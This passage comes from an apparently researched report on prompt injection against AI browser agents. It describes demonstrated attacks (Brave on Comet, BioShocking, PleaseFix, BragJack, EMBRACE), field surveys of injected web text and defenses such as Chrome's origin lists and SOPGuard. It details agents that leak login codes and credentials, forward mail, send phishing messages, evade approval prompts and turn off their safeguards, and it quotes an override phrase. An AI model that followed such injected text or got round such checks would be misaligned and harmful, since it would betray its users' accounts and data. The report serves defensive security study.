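An experiment could test this by comparing an agent in three setups: a browser profile logged in to test accounts, an empty browser where nobody can sign in, and an empty browser where a user is present and can sign in. All three would use the same attacks and the same mix of tasks, some of which require an account. The researchers would count completed tasks as well as successful attacks, because an agent could avoid every attack by doing nothing.

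The difference between the first two groups would show how much protection isolation can offer, and the third would show how much of that protection remains once people sign in. Wang and colleagues have published their code and test pages, so other researchers could build such an experiment by putting the private pages behind a login.

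## Attacks demonstrated on commercial products

Since August 2025, security researchers have published attacks on publicly available browser agents. They used signed-in accounts, so their demonstrations show what a misled agent can do in practice. Three of the seven attacks below began with hostile text in a page or message. The other four began with a forged request, a malicious extension or a flaw in the software around the browser, and isolation is a less clear-cut defense against those.

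| Attack | Made public | What the attacker controlled | In an isolated browser with no logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave's attack on Comet | August 2025 | A Reddit comment | Fails |
| Tainted memories | October 2025 | A page the user visited | Fails, unless the user visits the page in their own browser |
| BioShocking | June 2026 | A page with a puzzle | Fails |
| PleaseFix | March and August 2026 | An email, invitation or comment | Account theft fails, file theft may work |
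| Forged clicks in Claude in Chrome | July 2026 | Another extension | Fails if the extension is absent |
| BragJack | September 2026 | Another extension | Fails if the extension is absent |
| EMBRACE | October 2026 | Content opened in a coding tool's browser | Can work |

The last column is an inference from the access each attack needed, because the researchers did not repeat their attacks in an empty browser.

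### A login code read from Gmail

Brave's attack on Perplexity's Comet worked much like the forum example. Brave makes a competing browser, and its engineer Artem Chaikin examined other companies' products while Brave was developing its own agent. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, describes a Reddit post with one malicious comment, whose text the attacker had hidden behind a spoiler tag. The user only clicked a button to summarize the page.

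Comet's agent looked up the user's email address on their Perplexity account page and requested a login code for that account. It then opened Gmail, where the user was signed in, read the code, and posted the code and the address in a reply on Reddit. The attacker could use them to take over the Perplexity account, even though a one-time code is supposed to prove that the person logging in controls the mailbox.

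An isolated browser would have stopped this attack at the account page, which would have required a login, as would Gmail. Someone who only wants a summary of a public discussion also has little reason to sign in to their email when an agent suggests it. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib recommend separating agentic browsing from ordinary browsing for this reason, and question why an agent summarizing Reddit should be able to open the user's email.

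Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity made a first fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. By 13 August the attack appeared to fail. After Brave published its findings on 20 August, further tests showed that Perplexity still had not fully blocked this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again.

Trail of Bits reached a Gmail mailbox through Comet before the browser's release, and Brave later found a new way to do so. Both attacks relied on the agent's access to a signed-in Gmail account, which Perplexity's fixes did not remove.

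### Tainted memories

On 27 October 2025, within a week of the launch of ChatGPT Atlas, the security firm LayerX described an attack on the memory that ChatGPT carries between conversations. The attacker had to get the user to click a link to a web page the attacker controlled. That page made the user's browser send a forged request to ChatGPT. Because the user was signed in, the browser included their login credentials, and ChatGPT saved the attacker's instructions as a memory.

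The attacker did not have to mislead an agent at this stage, because the model became involved only later, when the user made an ordinary request and ChatGPT drew on the false memory. In LayerX's demonstration, the user asked for help writing a program, and ChatGPT added code that would download more code from the attacker's server. ChatGPT displayed a warning, but LayerX considered it easy to miss.

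The attack worked on ChatGPT users in any browser. LayerX considered Atlas users more exposed because Atlas kept them signed in to ChatGPT by default. LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI and withheld the technical details, which protected users but kept outsiders from checking the finding. LayerX did not mention a fix in its account.

Isolation would have helped only in part. If an agent had visited the malicious page in a browser with no ChatGPT login, the forged request would have changed nothing because it would have carried no login. But if the user had visited the page in their own logged-in browser, the false memory would have been saved to their ChatGPT account and been active on every device where they used it. An agent that draws on the account's memory could then receive the attacker's instructions even in a browser with no cookies. To prevent that, the user would need to turn memory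 off or delete the false entry.

LayerX also tested how well browsers blocked malicious pages already in circulation. Atlas blocked 6 of 103, or 5.8%, compared with 47% for Chrome and 53% for Edge. Comet and another agentic browser, Genspark, had blocked 7% in earlier tests. LayerX said Atlas users were up to 90% more vulnerable than Chrome or Edge users. By its percentages, Atlas let through about 1.8 times as many malicious pages as Chrome and twice as many as Edge.

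These results concern the chance of meeting hostile content (M in the loss calculation) and have little to do with logins. Ukani and colleagues' phishing test showed that an isolated browser can be just as bad at blocking hostile pages as a logged-in one.

### A puzzle that led to GitHub

In June 2026 LayerX published an attack called BioShocking that worked on six products: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Chrome extension. The user asked the agent to solve a puzzle on a page the attacker controlled. The puzzle rewarded answers that the agent should have recognized as false, such as wrong sums, which accustomed the agent to the idea that normal rules did not apply.

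The final step sent the agent to a private repository (a store of program code) on GitHub, where the user was signed in to a work account. The agent copied a server's login details from a file LayerX had planted there for the test and gave them to the attacker in its answer. In a real attack, the agent might have found something more valuable, or nothing, because the attacker would have to guess where the developer keeps passwords.

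The agents seem to have treated theft as a move in a game. A model trained to recognize suspicious commands may miss this kind of attack, because each step follows from the puzzle and the user did ask the agent to finish it. The same attack worked on products from six companies, so the weakness was not one developer's mistake.

LayerX had sent its reports to the other five companies in October 2025 and to Anthropic in January 2026. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, while Anthropic's patch failed. Perplexity closed or ignored the report, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not reply.

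In an isolated browser, GitHub would not have shown the private repository without a login. This protection would end once the user signed in to GitHub there, which developers often have reason to do.

LayerX also recommends that agents ask the user before they read sensitive data in a signed-in account. Agents more often ask for confirmation before actions such as sending a message or buying something. The BioShocking agents already had the credentials in the conversation by the time they reached such a step.

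### PleaseFix

In March 2026, the security firm Zenity first disclosed a family of attacks that it calls PleaseFix. The name refers to ClickFix, a scam that uses a fake error message to persuade people to run a harmful command. In PleaseFix, the attacker persuades the agent instead. Zenity calls the attacks "zero-click" because the victim does not have to click on anything malicious, although they do have to give the agent a task that leads it to the attacker's text.

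Zenity (2026) first demonstrated attacks on Comet, stealing local files and credentials from the password manager 1Password. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо в ящике, хаос в браузере*, describes the attack in more detail. The attacker sent a calendar invitation, and the user asked Comet to handle it. The agent then opened files on the user's computer and sent their contents to the attacker's server. In another version, the agent used an unlocked 1Password session to extract saved passwords and take over the whole account.

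Perplexity responded by blocking the agent from opening local files, which ended that form of the attack. Isolating the agent from the user's logins would not have been enough, because a separate browser on the same computer could still open the files if its maker allowed it, as Shapira and colleagues found with Browser Use. A remote browser would have had no access to the user's local files. The password theft, by contrast, depended on an unlocked password manager in the user's profile.

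At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity extended the attacks to Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Atlas and Copilot in Edge. The most damaging attack Antipov describes was on Claude. The attacker sent the user an ordinary-looking email. When the user asked Claude to summarize their latest messages, Claude read the email and ran JavaScript in the signed-in browser. The script forwarded Gmail messages to the attacker and could also give the attacker access to Google Drive files. According to Zenity, this worked even in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting.

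With access to the mailbox, the researchers also got into the victim's accounts at Slack, X and Claude.ai by intercepting the login codes or links that these sites send by email. The Claude.ai account held past conversations, uploaded files and connections to other services.

An isolated browser would protect the user much less here than in Brave's attack, because summarizing email requires access to the mailbox. Suppose the user signs in to Gmail in a browser with no other logins. The agent has no session for Slack or X, but an attacker can request a login code for either site from anywhere and have the agent read it. The same Google login would usually give the agent access to Drive too. Access to a mailbox can give an attacker access to many of the accounts registered to it, although staying signed out of them still helps where a site requires a password or a code from an authenticator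 app.

The earlier loss calculation treated the risk to each service as separate. If access to the mailbox also gives access to some of the other services, signing out of those services removes less risk than their individual values suggest.

In the attacks on Atlas, a comment under a post on X redirected the agent while it was doing a harmless task the user had given it involving the post. In one demonstration, Atlas opened WhatsApp Web and sent phishing messages to the victim's contacts. People are more likely to trust a message from someone they know, so one redirected agent could help the attacker reach many more victims.

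In the other demonstration, Atlas went to Amazon, put an item in the basket and changed the delivery address. It refused to press the final purchase button, but then asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete the order. Rufus had the same authority to make purchases and completed it. If OpenAI had put a technical block on purchases by Atlas, the order might still have gone through unless the block also covered conversations with shopping assistants.

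Neither of Zenity's attacks would have worked in a browser without WhatsApp and Amazon sessions, which a user who wanted help with a post on X didn't need. OpenAI had objected that the University of Washington's data theft on Atlas lacked a complete injection attack. Zenity's demonstrations address that objection because they show the whole attack, from an ordinary comment to messages sent in the victim's name.

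Zenity and the products' makers partly disagree about what needs fixing. *PleaseFix*, which Bargury (2026) presented for Zenity, lists the protections that each product gave up. Atlas let its agent bypass the same-origin policy, Gemini and Edge could reach services running on the user's own computer, Comet allowed access to the file system, and Claude could run scripts on any site. Bargury describes these as "design choices, not vulnerabilities". On this view, a patch for one malicious email doesn't solve the problem, because the agent keeps the abilities that made the email dangerous.

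Perplexity's block on local files supports that argument. Antipov reports that Zenity repeatedly got past injection filters and approval requests, while fixed technical limits held up better. But some abilities are harder to give up than others. Few people need a browser agent to read arbitrary files, whereas an agent must work across sites to compare prices or copy an appointment into a calendar.

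### Extensions that give the orders

An attacker may also be able to direct an agent without putting text on a page. The July 2026 finding about Claude in Chrome involved a second extension in the same browser.

The Hacker News (2026) traces the problem to ClaudeBleed, an earlier flaw that let other extensions send Claude any request. In May Anthropic restricted outside requests to a fixed set of tasks. The security firm Manifold Security then found that another extension could still start those tasks, which included reading the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google Doc with its comments. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, explains that Claude's extension waited for a click before starting any of nine tasks but did not check that a person had made the click.

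The attacker's extension needed permission to run a script on claude.ai, as The Hacker News points out, so Constantin's claim that any extension could do this is too broad. In the default mode, the user also had to approve the task. With "Act without asking" turned on, Claude read the data without the user's approval, and Manifold raised its rating from high to critical.

The approval box is weaker protection here than it may seem, because it describes a task that Claude normally offers and doesn't show that another extension made the request. Someone who often uses Claude to sort email might approve the request out of habit.

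Anthropic acknowledged the reports the next day and closed them as resolved, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026). The researchers objected that Anthropic had limited the tasks an outside extension could request but still let any extension request them. They found the relevant code unchanged eight releases later. TechRadar adds that the attack worked with the Opus, Sonnet and Fable models, so a model more resistant to prompt injection would not have stopped it.

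BragJack, which Forever Security published in September 2026, applied a similar idea to five products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains their shared design. One part of the assistant runs inside the browser, where it can see pages and act on them. The other part runs on the company's servers and sends the first part instructions through a company web page that the browser trusts, such as gemini.google.com.

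Extensions can change web pages, and browsers do not normally exempt the trusted one. With two permissions that are common among extensions, the attacker's extension put its own code into the company's page and gave orders from there. The consequences depended on the abilities each company had built into its assistant:

| What the extension could do | Chrome with Gemini | Comet | Edge | Opera Neon | Claude in Chrome |
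|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control the agent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read files on the computer | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Turn on the camera and microphone | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Take screenshots | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Obtain browsing history | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reward paid to the researchers | $7,000 | $7,000 | $5,000 | $900 | $600 |

Google fixed the flaw in Chrome in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge in July. Both flaws are listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with severity scores of 8.8 out of 10 for Chrome and 4.2 for Edge. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome are not listed there and rest on Forever Security's account, although all three makers paid for the reports.

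BragJack takes control of the agent through a malicious browser extension rather than a hostile web page. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) describes how the extension supplied the agent's complete instructions, so the model had no conflicting request from the user to notice. In one demonstration, the agent summarized the user's email and sent the summary out. In the loss calculation, O is close to 1 for this attack however well the model resists injected text, so Anthropic's low attack success rates for hostile web content are of little use in estimating the risk. M becomes the chance that the user has installed a malicious extension, or that an attacker has bought or hacked one the user already has.

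A malicious extension that the user has allowed to read and change every page can already copy their webmail without help from Claude or Copilot. An agent adds the most risk when the extension's own permissions are limited. Normally an extension can't turn on the camera unnoticed or read any file it likes, and one with access to only a few sites can't open the user's bank site. By controlling a built-in assistant, it could gain abilities that the user never granted it.

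A separate browser protects against this if it has no extensions and no logins. But OpenAI's built-in browser lets people add extensions, and someone who installs their usual ad blocker and signs in to their usual accounts there faces much of the same risk they had in Chrome.

If the user instructs an isolated agent through a company's website in their everyday browser, an extension that controls that page might also be able to send the agent instructions. The agent would still lack the logins saved in the everyday browser, but it could use any accounts the user had signed in to in the isolated one.

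### EMBRACE and the program beside the browser

On 29 October 2026, Forever Security disclosed EMBRACE, a set of flaws in the browsers built into five programming tools: Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. Programmers and their agents use these browsers to preview websites, read documentation and test what they have built. The browsers are isolated from the user's everyday browser, but this did not prevent the flaws.

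A coding tool needs broad access to the computer because it reads and changes files and runs programs. An ordinary browser is designed to keep web pages from doing these things. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* that each of the five tools had given its built-in browser abilities that a normal browser would never allow a web page. A malicious page could use those abilities to access the computer.

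*EMBRACE Flaws in 5 AI Coding Tools Enable Code Execution* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that attackers could run their own code, steal files and display a false web address across the five tools. In VS Code and Codex, a single file could read the developer's whole disk, according to *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026). *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) reports that attackers could also persuade agents to turn off their own safeguards.

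When Forever Security published its findings, the other three tools had fixes, but the flaws in Codex and VS Code were still open. Unlike prompt injection, flaws like these can be fixed completely, because the maker can remove web pages' extra abilities with an ordinary software change. A user can't tell from the outside whether the maker has done this, and an empty cookie store isn't evidence that it has.

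The Codex case shows especially clearly that a separate browser is not necessarily safe. In May 2026 its browser still accepted no logins, so it was well isolated if isolation is defined only by logins. But a developer's disk often holds source code, cloud access keys and passwords in configuration files, and a thief who obtains those may be able to open accounts that the browser itself could not.

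The false address display also weakens isolation. When the agent reaches a login page in an isolated browser, the user has to decide whether to sign in, and checking the address is one of the few tests available. If the browser displays the wrong address, even a careful user might enter a bank password on an attacker's site.

A remote browser would have protected the developer's disk from this kind of file theft, but not whatever the provider stored on the remote machine. Even with a remote browser, an attacker can reach the user's computer if the web account is linked to a program on it. In early November, Weizman reported in *ThisBash Escape* that an extension able to control claude.ai could make the more privileged Claude Desktop run code on the user's computer.

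EMBRACE adds assets unrelated to the browser's cookies, such as the developer's files, to the loss calculation. Removing the logins sets R to zero for an account that depends on them, but R for the files depends on which programs run alongside the browser and how well their makers have separated them. A local browser with no logins inside a powerful coding tool could therefore expose more than an ordinary browser signed in to one unimportant shop.

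### Possibility and frequency

A successful demonstration proves that an attack was possible on a particular version of a product. Zenity's attack on Claude, for instance, shows that approval requests don't always prevent email theft. A demonstration also reveals combinations that a list of the agent's abilities can easily omit. For example, someone who knew that Atlas refused to complete purchases might not think of combining it with Rufus.

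A demonstration gives much less information about how often an attack succeeds. LayerX reported that BioShocking worked on all six products but not how many attempts it took. A video of one success looks the same whether the attack works once in 100 attempts or 99 times. Researchers can also revise an attack until it works and publish only that version. Zenity's result is compatible with Anthropic's low attack success rates for Claude in Chrome, because Zenity was looking for an attack that worked, while Anthropic measured how often its chosen attacks succeeded.

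The researchers' employers often benefit from attention to these risks. LayerX, Zenity and Forever Security sell security products to companies, and Brave competes with the browser it tested. Zenity announced a $125 million funding round in the same August summary that promoted PleaseFix. Cornelißen describes the EMBRACE report as partly advertising but says its technical details are clear enough to follow.

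This interest casts more doubt on the claims about scale and severity than on whether the attacks worked. Makers have confirmed several of the attacks by issuing fixes or paying rewards. The evidence is strongest for BragJack on Chrome and Edge, where Google and Microsoft patched catalogued flaws. It is weaker for tainted memories, since LayerX withheld the details and reported no confirmation from OpenAI.

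None of the demonstrations required a victim outside the researchers' control. The Hacker News states that BragJack's attacks had not appeared in the wild, and PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* notes that Zenity's research did not confirm widespread exploitation. A user deciding whether to give an agent access to a mailbox can learn from these demonstrations what harm an attack might do, but needs observations of real websites to judge how often attacks might occur.

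## Injection attempts found on the open web

In the demonstrations, researchers wrote the comments and emails that made browser agents act against their users. Several teams have also searched live websites for injections that other people planted. Their findings help estimate M in the loss calculation, the chance that an agent encounters hostile text, and indicate what the people who write such text want.

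### Google's search of a web archive

For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. The archive includes blogs and forums with their comments, but leaves out most social media because it skips sites that require a login or disallow crawlers.

Google first searched for common injection phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most matches were harmless, often research papers or security articles that quoted an injection to explain it. Google then used its Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage fitted the surrounding document, and people reviewed the results.

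Many of the real injections were pranks, such as a hidden instruction to adopt a different tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to add useful context or promote their business. Others wanted AI systems to stay away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were attempts to get private data, and several were instructions to delete all the files on the user's computer.

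Google considered the file-deletion commands unlikely to work and thought most of their authors were experimenting or joking. It found little sign of the more advanced data-theft techniques that researchers published in 2025.

Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But it did not publish the number of pages, so the increase could have been from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

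### Twelve cases from Palo Alto Networks

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, took a more alarming view in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), calling injection "actively weaponized". Using data the company collects while monitoring the web, the team described 12 cases and 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing the injected text. It did not explain how its system recognized an injection.

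The most elaborate case was a page that used a fake discount and fake customer comments to sell military-style glasses. The seller had hidden 24 injection attempts in the page, in several languages and encodings, to make an AI ad checker approve it. Palo Alto Networks knew of no confirmed case of this kind of attack working on an ad checker in use.

Several other pages contained instructions meant to make an agent spend money. One was to transfer $5,000 through PayPal, another to make a donation, a third to buy a pair of running shoes, and a fourth to buy a "pro plan" by starting a Google login. An agent that followed them might have got closer to paying if the browser was already signed in to Google or PayPal.

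Of the team's detections, 28.6% were meant only to produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe. Another 14.2% were meant to destroy data, and 6.2% were meant to make unauthorized transactions. The report gives two different figures, 9.5% and 5.5%, for attempts to get past AI content checks. It doesn't give the total number of detections, so the 6.2% could be a few pages or thousands.

The severity ratings reflect what would happen if an injection worked. A hidden instruction for an AI system to delete its database therefore rates as "critical", even though Google thought similar commands were probably pranks. The techniques were also generally less advanced than those on the ad page. About 85% of the detections relied on persuasion, such as claiming to be an administrator, and 38% of the injected text was visible.

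### How common injections are

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) has the best count of injections. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then checked the matches, partly by reviewing groups of similar ones, to exclude tutorials and news articles. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. Adding results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387.

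The researchers sorted these by purpose, and some injections had more than one:

| Purpose | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly with nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a site, product or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract data | 13 | 10 |

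Of the 13 injections designed to extract data, nine targeted the system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model) and only four targeted other secrets. The most common template, used 3,504 times, was a request for a list of random numbers.

In the Common Crawl data, about one page in 124,000 contained an injection. An agent that read ten random pages per task would encounter an injection about once every 12,400 tasks, whereas the earlier loss calculation used an invented rate of one in 1,000. Even the lower rate overstates the danger, because most of these injections were not trying to harm a user. About half of the injections in the full collection were in HTTP headers, which a server sends along with a page. An agent that works from screenshots or the page's structure would not normally see these headers.

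The forum example depends on a stranger adding text to someone else's site. Khodayari and colleagues found injections in comments and other user contributions on only 127 pages, or about one in 9 million. Site operators wrote about 80% of the Common Crawl injections.

But agents read the user's inbox, search results and social media rather than random pages, and an attacker can choose where to put the text. The attacks on commercial products began with material such as a Reddit comment, an email and a calendar invitation. Common Crawl contains no private email or calendars and little social media, so these surveys could not measure the risk from several of the most important sources.

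The search method also finds crude attacks more easily than subtle ones. Google and Khodayari and colleagues both started from known phrases, so they would probably have missed a comment that claimed a discussion continued by email. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and give an archive's crawler an ordinary page. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound for these reasons, and add that it omits text inside images.

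### Attempted fraud and confirmed losses

Later reports describe clearer attempts at fraud. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026) describes ten live examples found by the security company Forcepoint. One was an instruction for AI agents to open a site's administration page, which could expose private controls if the agent were signed in as the site's owner. Another was the $5,000 PayPal request that Palo Alto Networks had already listed, so adding the two firms' cases would count it twice. Sewani wrote that every case ends with a real-world action, but identified no victim.

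Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, covers two malicious campaigns. The first targeted AI coding assistants with fake documentation for a programming library, according to Paganini's *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* (2026). It used hidden instructions for the assistant to pay $3.00, or about 0.0012 ether in cryptocurrency, according to OffSeq's threat-feed entry, which has the same title as Zscaler's report.

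SC Media reports that Zscaler linked the scammer to ten code repositories behind similar websites, some of which asked for small payments to settle copyright disputes. The operation looks more like a business than a prank. The second campaign tried to make AI models vouch for a fake version of DeBank, a cryptocurrency service, and SC Media calls it unsuccessful.

None of these reports identifies a real user who lost money or data through a browser agent. A confirmed case would need a victim outside the research team and evidence linking the loss to something the agent read. A malicious page is evidence only of an attempt, and stealing from a researcher's own test account shows only that the attack can work.

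Some incident records report tests and attempts as actual harm, so counting entries in the OECD's incident monitor would overstate the number of injuries. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the monitor, states that the two campaigns Zscaler reported caused "financial losses", but gives no victim or amount. The OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) describes Zenity's conference demonstrations as causing significant harm to users.

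### Why a real theft might go unrecorded

If the attack in the forum example succeeded against a real user, the mail server's log would look as if the user had opened the inbox. The mail provider might notice a new device or location if a thief copied the session cookie to another computer, but an agent working in the user's own browser uses the same device as the user.

*What It Is, Not What It Says* points out that browsers' own safeguards also assume a person is acting. For example, a browser may require a click before a page can open a pop-up, but an agent can supply the click. Even a site that detected the agent could not tell whether the agent was following the user's instructions or an attacker's, because the same agent carries out both.

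An agent's actions can be easier to trace when it uses a remote isolated browser. Its requests come from the provider's computers, and ChatGPT's cloud browser signs them, so if a user complained, the site could separate the agent's actions from the user's own. Investigators would then need the agent's record of what it had read to find out why it acted.

Users may never complain about a successful injection, because copying an email leaves the original in place and a $3 charge is easy to overlook. The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* reports that none of the six agents tested flagged the theft, and that they afterwards described it as a completed objective. A user whose stolen password was used in an attack weeks later might reasonably blame a breach at another company.

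When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages in January 2026, they could no longer find about a third of the injections that had been in the pages' HTML elements.

The field data may also be too old to show how criminals respond to browser agents. The October 2025 crawl took place the same month OpenAI launched Atlas. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then, before Atlas or Comet existed. The people who wrote those injections were probably targeting scrapers and chatbots. Google expects attacks to become more common and more skilled as agents become more useful targets and automation makes attacks cheaper.

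### The case for low risk

The lack of confirmed victims is still some evidence that thefts are rare, because many security companies are looking for a first victim and would gain a lot of attention by finding one. The strength of that evidence depends on what proportion of thefts become public, which nobody knows. If one in ten did, there would be only about a 5% chance that 28 thefts produced no public case. If one in 1,000 did, the chance would be the same for 3,000 thefts.

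Defenses against these injections may be working. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of the injections the team had found. Closed-source models, the kind behind most commercial browser agents, followed the injected instructions in 5 of 800 runs and pointed out the injection in about a quarter. Small open models followed them in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that an instruction was hidden.

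The low rates should be read with caution. Some models failed because the full page code was too long for them, and these failures counted as neither obeying nor resisting. In six runs, a model recognized the injection and followed it anyway. The models also had no browser to control, so the test measured only whether the text changed their answers. Still, the injections now on the web seem much weaker than those researchers refine against a particular product, and product makers' tests suggest that their safeguards would stop many of them.

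Criminals may also have better options than attacking browser agents. Phishing can target anyone with an email account, while someone attacking a browser agent has to guess which product will read the page and which accounts it can use. Attacks on AI systems that review content are easier to plan, because the attacker knows what the system has to decide. The ad page was one example. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes another, in which people misusing its servers to run proxies added thousands of lines telling AI code reviewers that the program was legitimate.

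Criminal interest may be growing, though. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* reported in August 2026 that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at AI agents. Developing these tools doesn't show that criminals have stolen anything with them, but it does make criminal indifference a less convincing explanation for future findings than for those from 2025.

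### Records that could settle the question

Working defenses, weak criminal interest and unnoticed thefts could all contribute to the lack of known victims. They would leave different patterns in records that makers, websites and researchers could collect:

| Record | If defenses work | If criminals have little interest | If thefts go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious injections per million pages that agents read | Many | Few | Enough to cause losses |
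| Share of those injections that agents obey | Very low | Could be high or low | High enough to cause losses |
| Unwanted account actions found by checking agents' histories | Few | Few | More than users reported |
| Strangers' use of passwords planted in decoy accounts | Rare | Rare | Repeated |

The first two records make it possible to tell strong defenses from a lack of attacks. Makers are best placed to collect them because their software has access to both the page and the agent's response. They would need to check a random sample of sessions as well as those their filters flagged, because attacks the filters missed would otherwise go uncounted. To protect users' privacy, they would also need to get consent or remove personal details before anyone reviewed the sessions.

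To find unwanted actions, a bank or mail provider could ask customers who dispute an action whether an agent was running at the time. With the customer's permission, it could then compare its own log with the agent's history. That history would have to include the text of the pages the agent visited, because the pages may have changed before anyone investigates.

Researchers could run the decoy test themselves by sending agents to live websites with accounts that contain unique passwords. If a stranger later tried one of those passwords, the researchers would know that it had leaked and could trace when the agent had read it. But at the rate found in the October 2025 crawl, agents would have to read about 4 million random pages to encounter about 32 injections, most of them harmless. So researchers would need to concentrate on inboxes, social media and other places where attackers have more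 reason to look for agents.

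## Technical limits placed on a logged-in agent

The maker of a browser agent can keep the user signed in but restrict what the agent does with those logins. In the loss calculation, isolated browsing sets R, the chance that an asset is within reach, to zero for every account that depends on a saved login. A narrower limit lowers R only for the accounts a task doesn't need, or lowers T, the chance that the harmful step gets through. Google and OpenAI have built such limits into products, and academic researchers have built others as prototypes. The people who designed the limits ran nearly all the published tests of them.

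### Chrome's lists of permitted origins

Google designed Chrome's agent on the assumption that a hostile page may mislead the model that reads it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) calls this model the planner. Other components, which do not read page content, control which sites the planner may use and check whether each action fits the user's request.

Google calls the permitted sites Agent Origin Sets and divides them into two lists for each task. The agent can only read pages from read-only origins, but it can read, click and type on read-writable ones. If a user asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could be read-only and the grocery shop read-writable. The agent could then enter the ingredients on the shop's site but could not post anything on the recipe site. If an origin is on neither list, Chrome withholds its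 content from the model, even when that content appears in a frame on a permitted page.

When the planner tries to use a new origin, a gating function checks whether the origin is relevant to the task. An attacker can't influence the gating function with text on a page, because the function never receives that text. Chrome runs the same check when a page tries to send the browser to a new origin.

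The planner could also leak data by writing it into a web address, so Chrome restricts model-generated addresses to known, public ones. This fixed check, which involves no model, should stop Trail of Bits' trick of hiding stolen data in an invented subdomain.

The User Alignment Critic is a second Gemini model that checks each action the planner proposes. It receives data about the action but no unfiltered web content, and it approves or rejects the action based on the user's stated goal. After a rejection, the planner gets feedback and tries again. If the planner keeps failing, it can hand control back to the user.

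The critic's isolation makes it harder to fool but also gives it less information for judging an action. In OpenAI's example of the resignation letter, the user had asked for an out-of-office reply, so sending an email was a plausible action. The critic could catch the substitution only if the data it received included the recipient or the text, and Parker does not list what that data contains. An attacker may also still influence the critic indirectly, because the planner reads the hostile page before proposing the action.

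Google tests these layers with automated attacks hosted on malicious sites built for testing, and uses the attacks' success rate to judge changes to the software. It did not publish these rates with the design. It offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaking the agent's security boundaries.

### What Chrome ships now

Google launched the agent, called auto browse, on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). The first version of the origin limits tracked only the read-writable list. Google said it wanted to see the effect on people's tasks before tuning the limits.

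In an audit at about that time, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini in Chrome read frames from other origins. The version they tested may have had no separate limit on reading, or Chrome may have classified the frames as relevant to the task.

In a newer description from August, *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) wrote that Chrome still had the critic and limited the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task". Berschadski does not mention a separate read-only list.

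The published code of Chromium (2025) puts the check on moving to new origins behind a feature switch. Other settings control whether the browser asks the user or a server about a new origin, and whether it compares exact origins or whole sites. For example, docs.google.com and mail.google.com are separate origins on the same site, so with a site-level check, permission to use someone's documents could also cover their mail, unless Chrome listed the mail address as sensitive.

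Google can set such switches differently for different users, so the code doesn't show what a particular copy of Chrome does. It remains unclear whether Chrome now enforces the read-only list.

### SOPGuard's labels

Chrome's lists limit where the agent can go. SOPGuard, the defense that Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS, limits where data can go. Suppose that a user has the agent check some orders at pharmacy.example and then fill in a survey at survey.example. SOPGuard works in four steps:

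1. **Label the data.** When the agent reads the orders, SOPGuard stores the text in a database with the pharmacy's origin.
2. **Carry the labels forward.** If the agent adds up the cost of the orders, the total may not appear on any page. SOPGuard asks the model which stored items it used and gives the total their labels. A result based on two origins gets both labels.
3. **Compare before writing.** When the agent is about to type into the survey, SOPGuard looks the text up in the database. If it finds no match, it asks the model where the text came from. It then compares the labels with the survey's origin.
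4. **Ask the user.** If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses, names the two origins and offers the buttons "Approve" and "Deny".

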